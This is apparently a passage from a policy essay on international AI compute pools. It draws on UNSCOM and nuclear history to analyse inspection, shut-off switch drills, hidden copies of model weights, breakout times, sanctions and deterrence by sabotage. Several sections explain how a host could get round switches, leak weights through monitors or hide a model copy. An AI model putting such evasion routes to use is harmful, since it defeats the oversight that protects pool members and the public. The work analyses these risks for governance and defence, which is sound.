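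Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents, and Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM, gave a serious reason to doubt his report. Ekeus said Iraqi technicians were dismantling the stations "all the time" and would have noticed anything out of place. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the report. Two months earlier, American officials had admitted receiving intelligence from the inspections but called it a by-product (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

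UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation that listened to the Iraqi units hiding weapons, but that operation made UNSCOM dependent on the United States in another way. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* relayed a report that a device UNSCOM used in 1998 sent its recordings to the US National Security Agency, which returned only some of the information.

UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not end its inspections, but they did make it harder to send UNSCOM back. The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring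 Regime*. The staff of UNSCOM's successor were UN employees, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*.

Hans Blix, who led the new commission, thought intelligence agencies could tell inspectors where to look but should expect nothing in return. According to Powell (2004), in *Seeking the Truth*, he also thought Iraq had been right to fear that inspectors' findings on its permitted weapons would reach foreign agencies and become target lists.

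### Military work and model weights

A compute pool can copy the staffing reforms. It should employ its own inspectors, and no single member should build and maintain the monitoring equipment. Iraq had consented to the cameras, but if Gellman is right, it had not consented to what the technicians put inside the relays.

Managed access is harder to copy because it lets the inspected state log off its computers, which AI inspectors need to examine. The chemical treaty also gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them into the site. Chemicals can leave traces for much longer than that, but an operator can delete a training job in minutes. Inspectors at a chemical site can watch the exits for vehicles, but this would not catch model weights leaving a data centre through a cable.

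A pool would need to install its monitors in advance and tightly limit what they could send out. If each device could send one kilobyte a day, one device would take more than five million years to leak a two-terabyte model. The limit would barely protect short secrets, however, because a 32-byte decryption key would fit in a single report. The host should therefore be able to read every report before it leaves, and the format should leave as little room as possible for random-looking data that could hide a message.

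Military sites pose a further problem because the number and location of their chips may be secret. Location checks can be made deliberately imprecise. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip could delay its reply so that the timing confirms only that it is somewhere in the permitted region. But inspectors need an address to read serial numbers, and an adversary who obtained a full register could use it as a list of targets. A restrictive pool has to choose between exposing such sites to some inspection and accepting a gap in its assurance.

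### A member's checks on the pool

Inspection also protects members. A government that has paid for machines in another country can check in four main ways whether it still has the control it was promised.

The simplest test of national control is a shut-off drill, in which the member triggers its switch, or withholds its licence renewal, and sees whether the machines stop. An hour's drill on 100,000 chips would cost $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If 12 monthly drills all succeeded, the switch could still have a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Fifty-two successful weekly drills would lower that limit to about 6% and cost $10.4 million, or 0.6% of what the chips could earn in a year. The drills should be unannounced, and the member needs its own evidence that the machines have stopped, such as readings from a power meter it controls.

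Members can also inspect the firmware, the basic software that runs the chips and their switches. If the pool publishes the code, each member can compile it, compute a digital fingerprint, and compare it with the one the machines report. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. But an altered chip could report the correct fingerprint while running other firmware, so members would also need to take sample chips apart.

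Jointly built hardware would make members less dependent on any one manufacturer. Two members could each supply a guarantee processor, with all data passing through both. If each processor had a 10% chance of containing a hidden leak, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 1%. But either supplier could shut down the machines by making its processor stop working. The AI chip between the two processors would probably still be American.

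Finally, a member can post its own staff at the site to read the meters, watch maintenance work and look for new cables. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, so a small country would need about 50 to cover ten sites. It could save money by sharing teams with other members or watching only the sites that hold the weights. The host would have reason to restrict these visitors, given what American technicians reportedly did in Iraq. Ekeus's objection also suggests that such checks may guarantee little. If Gellman is right, Iraqi specialists repeatedly took the relay stations apart and still missed the antennas.

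### Hidden copies and ways round the switch

A member can test its switch by using it, but it has no comparable test for whether somebody has copied the weights. Suppose the member thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch is faulty, and that a drill would reveal a fault 95% of the time. After one successful drill, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.6%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has a hidden copy of the weights, and that a search would find one 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a copy falls only to about 7%.

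Taking apart a sample of chips would also be more likely to expose preparations to keep a large run going than preparations to steal a model. To continue a large run after the switch had stopped the other machines, someone might need to alter 1,000 of the pool's 100,000 chips. If every alteration were recognisable, taking apart 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At about $31,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million. But a two-terabyte model fits in the memory of only 25 H100s, and if a thief altered just those 25, the same sample would have a 7% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% would mean destroying about 11,300 chips, worth some $350 million.

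The host could also get around the switch by copying a saved version of an unfinished model and continuing the training on other machines. Every drill would still succeed, because the switch would stop all the chips it was connected to.

The best technical reply is a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for devices, so far only designed, that could encrypt weights for particular recipients and record every transfer. Members could then check a claim that the weights had gone only to a listed set of machines and that none of these had passed them on. Checking known devices would replace an impossible search for copies. The claim would still be false if one device leaked, and it would not cover copies made before the system was in place.

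A hidden copy of the model could be useful even without a large data centre. A public service with millions of users would need one, but four ordinary servers with eight H100s each could run a single copy, and an intelligence agency might need no more than that to search for weaknesses in foreign networks. An installation of that size would be very hard to find.

A more practical reply is that members don't need certainty. A government that rents a foreign model today has no switch, staff or sample chips for checking its supplier, so an imperfect pool may still be an improvement. This argument is good for a capability pool but weaker for a restrictive pool, which a single cheat can defeat. Nuclear inspectors also cannot prove that a state has no secret programme, but producing bomb material usually takes large plants, whereas a stolen model can be run without them.

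### What a large host and a small member would keep

Suppose a large member hosts half the pool's machines, which a domestic company operates, while a small member holds 2% of the shares and hosts none. The large member would lose little except secrecy through inspection, but the small member would depend on inspection for most of its control.

The host could go on using its machines under a registry, inspections and monitoring, though some secret work might have to move or stop. If the chips needed licences, the host could use them only with the consent of whoever signed the licences. The small member could run test jobs to see whether it was receiving the computing hours it had paid for, but it could not make the host deliver them. Keeping a copy of the joint model in its own country would protect it better. Running one copy would take four servers containing about $1 million worth of chips,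 which most governments could afford.

The host could refuse to run a job at its own site whatever the inspectors found. It would lose the power to approve jobs alone if the machines ran only work that other states had also signed. The same arrangement would give a small member a say over machines it could never have bought. If six of nine members had to approve a run, the small member would need three allies to block one. Inspectors' reports would help it decide when to try to block a run, but its refusal would not affect a copy already running elsewhere.

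The host could always halt the pooled compute by cutting the power. After enough drills, the small member's shutdown switch would be reasonable protection against accidents and a company that ignored the rules. It would be much less reliable against the host government unless the chips needed licences that expire. Members cannot yet buy chips with licences secure enough to resist a government.

The host could seize the buildings, but if the chips were locked, the seizure would be far less valuable and the host would depend on its partners or on the country that made the locks. The small member would have no machines to take back and could at most claim its money, perhaps after a wait like the one in the *Wimbledon* case. Inspection could not retrieve model weights that others had copied, so the small member should insist on receiving its own copy when it joins, while the others still want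 its signature.

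## What follows a breach when members keep their own armed forces

A host state can seize the pooled data centre on its soil because it has police and soldiers there and its partners do not. In a capability pool, the damage would be mostly financial. If ten members had each paid $2 billion for a shared cluster and the host took it after a year, each of the other nine would lose a share then worth about $1.6 billion and would have to rent machines elsewhere. In a restrictive pool, the host could use the machines to train the kind of model the members had promised not to build, and the others would have to stop it before it finished.

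### The first six weeks

If the host of 100,000 H100-class chips expelled its partners' staff, cut their connections and started a forbidden training run, the partners would notice within minutes that their own jobs had stopped, but they might not know why. The host could blame a fire and say it was keeping foreign engineers out for their own safety. A treaty could shorten this period of uncertainty by treating any outage as a breach if the host kept inspectors out for more than, say, 48 hours. A host that diverted only some of the chips and left its partners' jobs running might escape notice for much longer.

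The MIRI draft agreement shows how fast a formal response might be. It gives a state accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the agreement's council then calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

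If the council took three days to call the inspection and three more to rule on the host's refusal, it would find a breach on day 12. Governments might need another month to put sanctions into force, for a total of six weeks. But the council can call an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A pool should at least bar an accused host from voting on its own case.

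### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that seizes or hides chips needs to finish a forbidden training run. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100-class chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times the size of GPT-4's, would therefore take

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. With 500,000 chips it would take 29 days.

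Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that any plan based on verification has to compare the time to discovery with the time to breakout, and ask whether states could disrupt the project in between. If discovery takes *d* days, a decision *v* days and an effective response *r* days, the other members succeed only if

*d* + *v* + *r* < *b*,

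where *b* is the breakout time. After the six weeks described above, a host with 100,000 chips would have done 29% of the run, and its partners would have 103 days left for sanctions to change its mind. A host with 500,000 chips would have finished almost two weeks before the sanctions began.

The inequality also gives a limit on how many chips one host should hold. If the members need 60 days to stop a run, no host should have more than about 240,000. The limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability drops threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would be 80,000 a year later. Breakout times shrink at the same rate:

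| Years after the treaty starts | Breakout with 100,000 chips | Breakout with 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 48 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 1 day |

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold. Another advance of that size would cut 145 days to 20.

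These figures assume that the host already knows how to train the model. If it also had to repeat all the experiments, 100,000 chips would need between 21 months and four years, assuming the final run took a share of development compute in the range that Denain and Wu found. But a member of a joint project would probably have the project's code and research results, and might seize an unfinished model along with the chips. If the joint run was 80% complete, the host would need only 29 more days. If the pool had finished the model, the host could start using it at once.

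Some critics of the MIRI draft would rather destroy the chips than monitor them, since a state without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to break out. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft allows a faster breakout, but they want to preserve the economic value of running existing models. They think good verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

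### Hamilton on war between members

If sanctions fail, the other members must decide whether to use force. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 16* (December 1787) that when a member of a confederacy defied the union, "the only constitutional remedy is force" (quoted in Constituting America's *Federalist No. 16*, 2010). Using force meant war between members, and he expected the first such war to end the union.

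Hamilton thought a quieter end was more likely. States that had obeyed would seldom want to fight one that had not, and would find it easier to copy its example, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". Copying would be more dangerous in a restrictive compute pool than it was in his union. When a state copied its neighbours and stopped paying, Congress lost money, but a host that copied a seizure would start another forbidden run. Even a host that had wanted the treaty to last might do this to avoid being the only one without the model.

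Besides war and surrender, the two options he describes, members of a modern pool could restrict trade with the host. Congress lacked that power under the Articles of Confederation. But trade restrictions take time to work, and the host of a large data centre might need to hold out for only a month.

### The two nuclear plans of 1946

The United States made two proposals for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and they dealt with the problem of seizure differently. The first was the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), published in March. It is usually named after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee's board of consultants. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the consultants unanimously rejected a system that left dangerous work to national governments and relied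 on inspectors to catch cheating. The consultants wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants.

A country could seize any nuclear plant on its territory, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. A government that took over the plants on its territory would clearly signal that it was preparing for war, and other nations would have plants of their own with which to respond. The plan did not depend on anyone's promise to punish the offender.

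Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version in June. He demanded immediate and certain punishment for violators, and wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing their own punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls, and he refused any change to the veto. Most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the Americans and their allies would decide who was guilty. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

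At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan never took effect. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's demand for punishment had added nothing to the treaty and had made Soviet acceptance almost impossible. His objection is persuasive when the violator is a great power, because abolishing its veto makes punishment lawful but the other states must still be able and willing to fight.

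Removing the accused member's vote is more useful in a compute pool than in Baruch's plan, because the pool has milder penalties than war. The treaty could let the other members act without a host's consent to suspend its machine time, keep its deposit or stop renewing its chip licences, and could leave any use of force to individual governments. A state that feared a hostile majority would find this easier to accept than Baruch's terms, though it would still face some risk.

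### Half the pool in the United States

Forethought's plan to put half its project's compute in the United States can be judged by the Acheson-Lilienthal principle that a seizure should be obvious and should leave no state far ahead. The table compares that plan with an equal division among all nine founders. It assumes a pool of one million H100-class chips and, under Forethought's plan, an equal split of the non-American half among the other eight founders.

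| Who seizes its share | Chips seized | Days to finish the run | Days for all the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under Forethought's plan | 500,000 | 29 | 29 |
| Canada, under Forethought's plan | 62,500 | 231 | 15 |
| Any founder, if each hosts a ninth | 111,000 | 130 | 16 |

The plan passes the test for Canada but fails it for the United States. Canada's partners could finish their own model more than seven months before Canada did. For the United States, the equal figures in the first row overstate the other founders' position, because they would first have to agree among themselves and then link sites in eight countries. Each of those founders would need 231 days working alone. The United States also has far more compute outside any pool.

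An equal division would restore some balance, but it would make the project less attractive to the United States, the country it most needs. Forethought argues that placing data centres in the United States makes American membership more likely, and that electricity there is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand. Its plan relies heavily on shut-off switches and a split key to guard against an American seizure, and this hardware would have to work against the government that controls the buildings.

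The nuclear principle was also based on the assumption that a nation would have to seize something visible. Sending soldiers to seize a data centre would be as clear a signal as sending them to seize a uranium plant, but a host that had secretly copied the model weights might not need to seize the data centre.

### What the other members could withhold

The possible responses differ most in how soon they would affect a run already under way:

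| Response | When it would affect the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting access to other pooled machines and models | At once, if the run needs them | The host may already have all it needs |
| Trade and financial sanctions | After months | They also hurt members that trade with the host |
| Stopping chip supplies | After a year or more | Installed chips keep working |
| Shut-off switch or expiring licences | Within hours or days | No available version is secure against a government |
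| Cyberattack | Within days or weeks | The host may repair the damage or retaliate |
| Military strike | Within hours | It may start a war |

Loss of access works best as a penalty against a host that depends on the rest of the pool. A government that used a joint model in its hospitals, and had no copy of its own, would face trouble within hours. The United States, with its own developers and most of the chips, would be little affected. Forethought's draft treaty goes further than loss of access. It would exclude countries that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade, and it makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership.

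Halting chip supplies would be the allies' strongest peaceful means of pressure on the United States, which depends on several of them to make chips. But it would work far too slowly to interrupt a training run. If 5% of the seized chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, it would lose only about 2% of its capacity in 145 days. The threat might still deter a host from seizing the site if the host expected to need several more generations of hardware. It would have less effect on a government that thought one model would give it a lasting military lead.

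These differences favour penalties that start automatically. If the treaty suspended the host's access, froze its deposit and stopped chip deliveries as soon as inspectors reported a refusal, the other members would save most of the month that sanctions might otherwise take. They would have to vote to lift the penalties, so a government that wanted to wait could no longer protect the host by delaying.

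### Threats of sabotage and strikes

Some proposals rely on fear of attack to prevent a breach. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly or lose control of its AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

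The attacks would escalate in steps. Governments would begin with espionage, then covertly sabotage the training process or the model. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

They also doubt that a state could protect its machines. Existing defences cannot reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in. To make the standoff less dangerous, they want governments to agree on what each level of attack means, inspect one another's projects, build large data centres far from cities and install joint off-switches.

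Emery-Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to an international monopoly. If its machines were somewhere vulnerable, any major power could stop them with a conventional strike, which would serve as a crude shut-off switch that needs no special chips. The IOCCR proposal combines this idea with MAIM. It includes a collective shut-off switch, and any state with the means could also attack a remote site if the organisation or its host became dangerous. Its author hopes that spreading these powers will stop any one state, or the organisation itself, from escaping control, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

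The MIRI draft would also let an individual state hack, seize or destroy AI hardware if it had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The state would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council would review the action, and other parties would promise not to retaliate.

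That promise would not bind a state outside the treaty. The draft also describes such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments reject the view that Article 51 allows strikes on a threat that has not yet appeared.

### Escalation, mistakes and unequal power

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the people running a project believe that others might attack it. If they think the threat is a bluff, they will continue, and the other side must then back down or attack. The deterrent would also probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make projects smaller and harder to find. However, the paper notes that an unrestrained race for AGI would also make war more likely, and that a slower pace would leave more time for safety research. Deterrence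 compares well with a race on these points, but a pool that worked without military threats would be safer than either.

A state might also attack by mistake. Suppose that hosts seize a site in 2% of years, that warning signs accompany 90% of seizures, and that fires, faults or poor intelligence produce similar signs in 5% of other years. Then 73% of alarms would be false. The state could reduce this risk by asking for immediate access. If 95% of guilty hosts and 10% of innocent ones refused, a refusal would raise the chance of a real seizure from 27% to 78%, but a government that then bombed the site would still be attacking an innocent host more than one time in five.

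Covert sabotage kills fewer people, but it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs behave unpredictably even without interference, which gives attackers cover. The same unpredictability could lead a host to mistake a fault for an attack and retaliate against an innocent partner. Staff posted at a partner's site to check its machines would also know how to damage them, so the host would have more reason to keep those staff out.

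The hardest objection for a pool of allies is unequal military power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it, and that governments could increase both. A pool gives its members better information, but it does not give New Zealand a way to threaten data centres in Virginia. Seven of the other eight founders in Forethought's plan have defence treaties with the United States, so they would be very unlikely to bomb it.

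The historical cases that Scher and colleagues cite have the same limitation, because in each one the attackers were much stronger than the target. The cases include the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They suggest that a strong member could punish a weak host, but provide little evidence about how small members could restrain a strong one.

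Joint off-switches would reduce the imbalance between strong and weak members, because a small state's vote can count as much as a large one's. Cyberattacks might too, since they need fewer resources than an air force. Until secure off-switches exist, a right to use force would mainly add to the power of the members that already have the most.

### Leaving lawfully

A host could avoid an open breach by leaving the pool first. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection into undeclared plutonium production, but suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal, claiming it owed only one more day's notice. The treaty's members have never agreed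 whether this was valid.

North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week under Resolution 1718, but they did not end the programme. Other governments had far more time to respond than members of a compute pool would have, and they used much of it to negotiate. Their experience suggests that a pool's members should agree on their response before anyone leaves. But North Korea was already poor and isolated, so a country with more trade to lose might give way sooner.

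The MIRI draft tries to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's by requiring 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to send its larger chip clusters abroad or make them permanently unusable, under international supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could still attack it. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they can readily find in earlier treaties. Members would also lose one of the powers they might most want to keep, the ability to leave with their own machines. A state acting in bad faith could still leave without notice, as North Korea nearly did, and keep the chips.

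Scher and colleagues mention three stronger arrangements that their draft leaves out: switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, chips that need several states' approval to keep running, and data centres in third countries. Placing data centres in third countries needs no new hardware. The host could still seize the machines, but a small country without its own AI developers would have more trouble using them and would be easier to pressure.

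A capability pool can be more generous to members that leave. A member that lends chips could take them home after giving notice, while a departing host could buy out its partners. If ten equal members had paid $20 billion for a cluster with a five-year life, it would be worth about $12 billion after two years, and the host would owe the other nine $10.8 billion for their shares. The treaty could require the host to deposit part of the buyout money in an account abroad when it joined, because its partners would have little hope of collecting it later.

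### Breaches in federal and confederal pools

A federal pool would be better at exposing a breach. Hamilton argued in the same essay that when a union depends on state governments to carry out its laws, they can defeat a law by doing nothing. When the union gives orders directly to people, a state government that wants to obstruct those orders has to do so openly. A host in a confederal pool could obstruct a stop order by claiming to study it for weeks. In a federal pool, the host would have to send officials to the operator to countermand the order, and the other members would then know what kind of breach they faced.

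Once the host has sent in soldiers, the options are nearly the same under both designs. In either case, the common body can suspend access or refuse a licence, but member governments control trade sanctions and armed forces. A federal body could order member countries' companies to stop dealing with the host without waiting for each parliament, which might save weeks, but it could not order any member's armed forces to act.

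Giving the pool an army would remove this difference between law and power, but its members would lose the independence most of them want to keep. An army might not prevent a war either. When southern states seceded from the United States in 1860 and 1861, they seized federal forts and arsenals on their territory, and the federal government fought for four years to restore its authority. A pool without an army has more reason to keep each host's share small enough that the other members would have time to respond if the host seized it.
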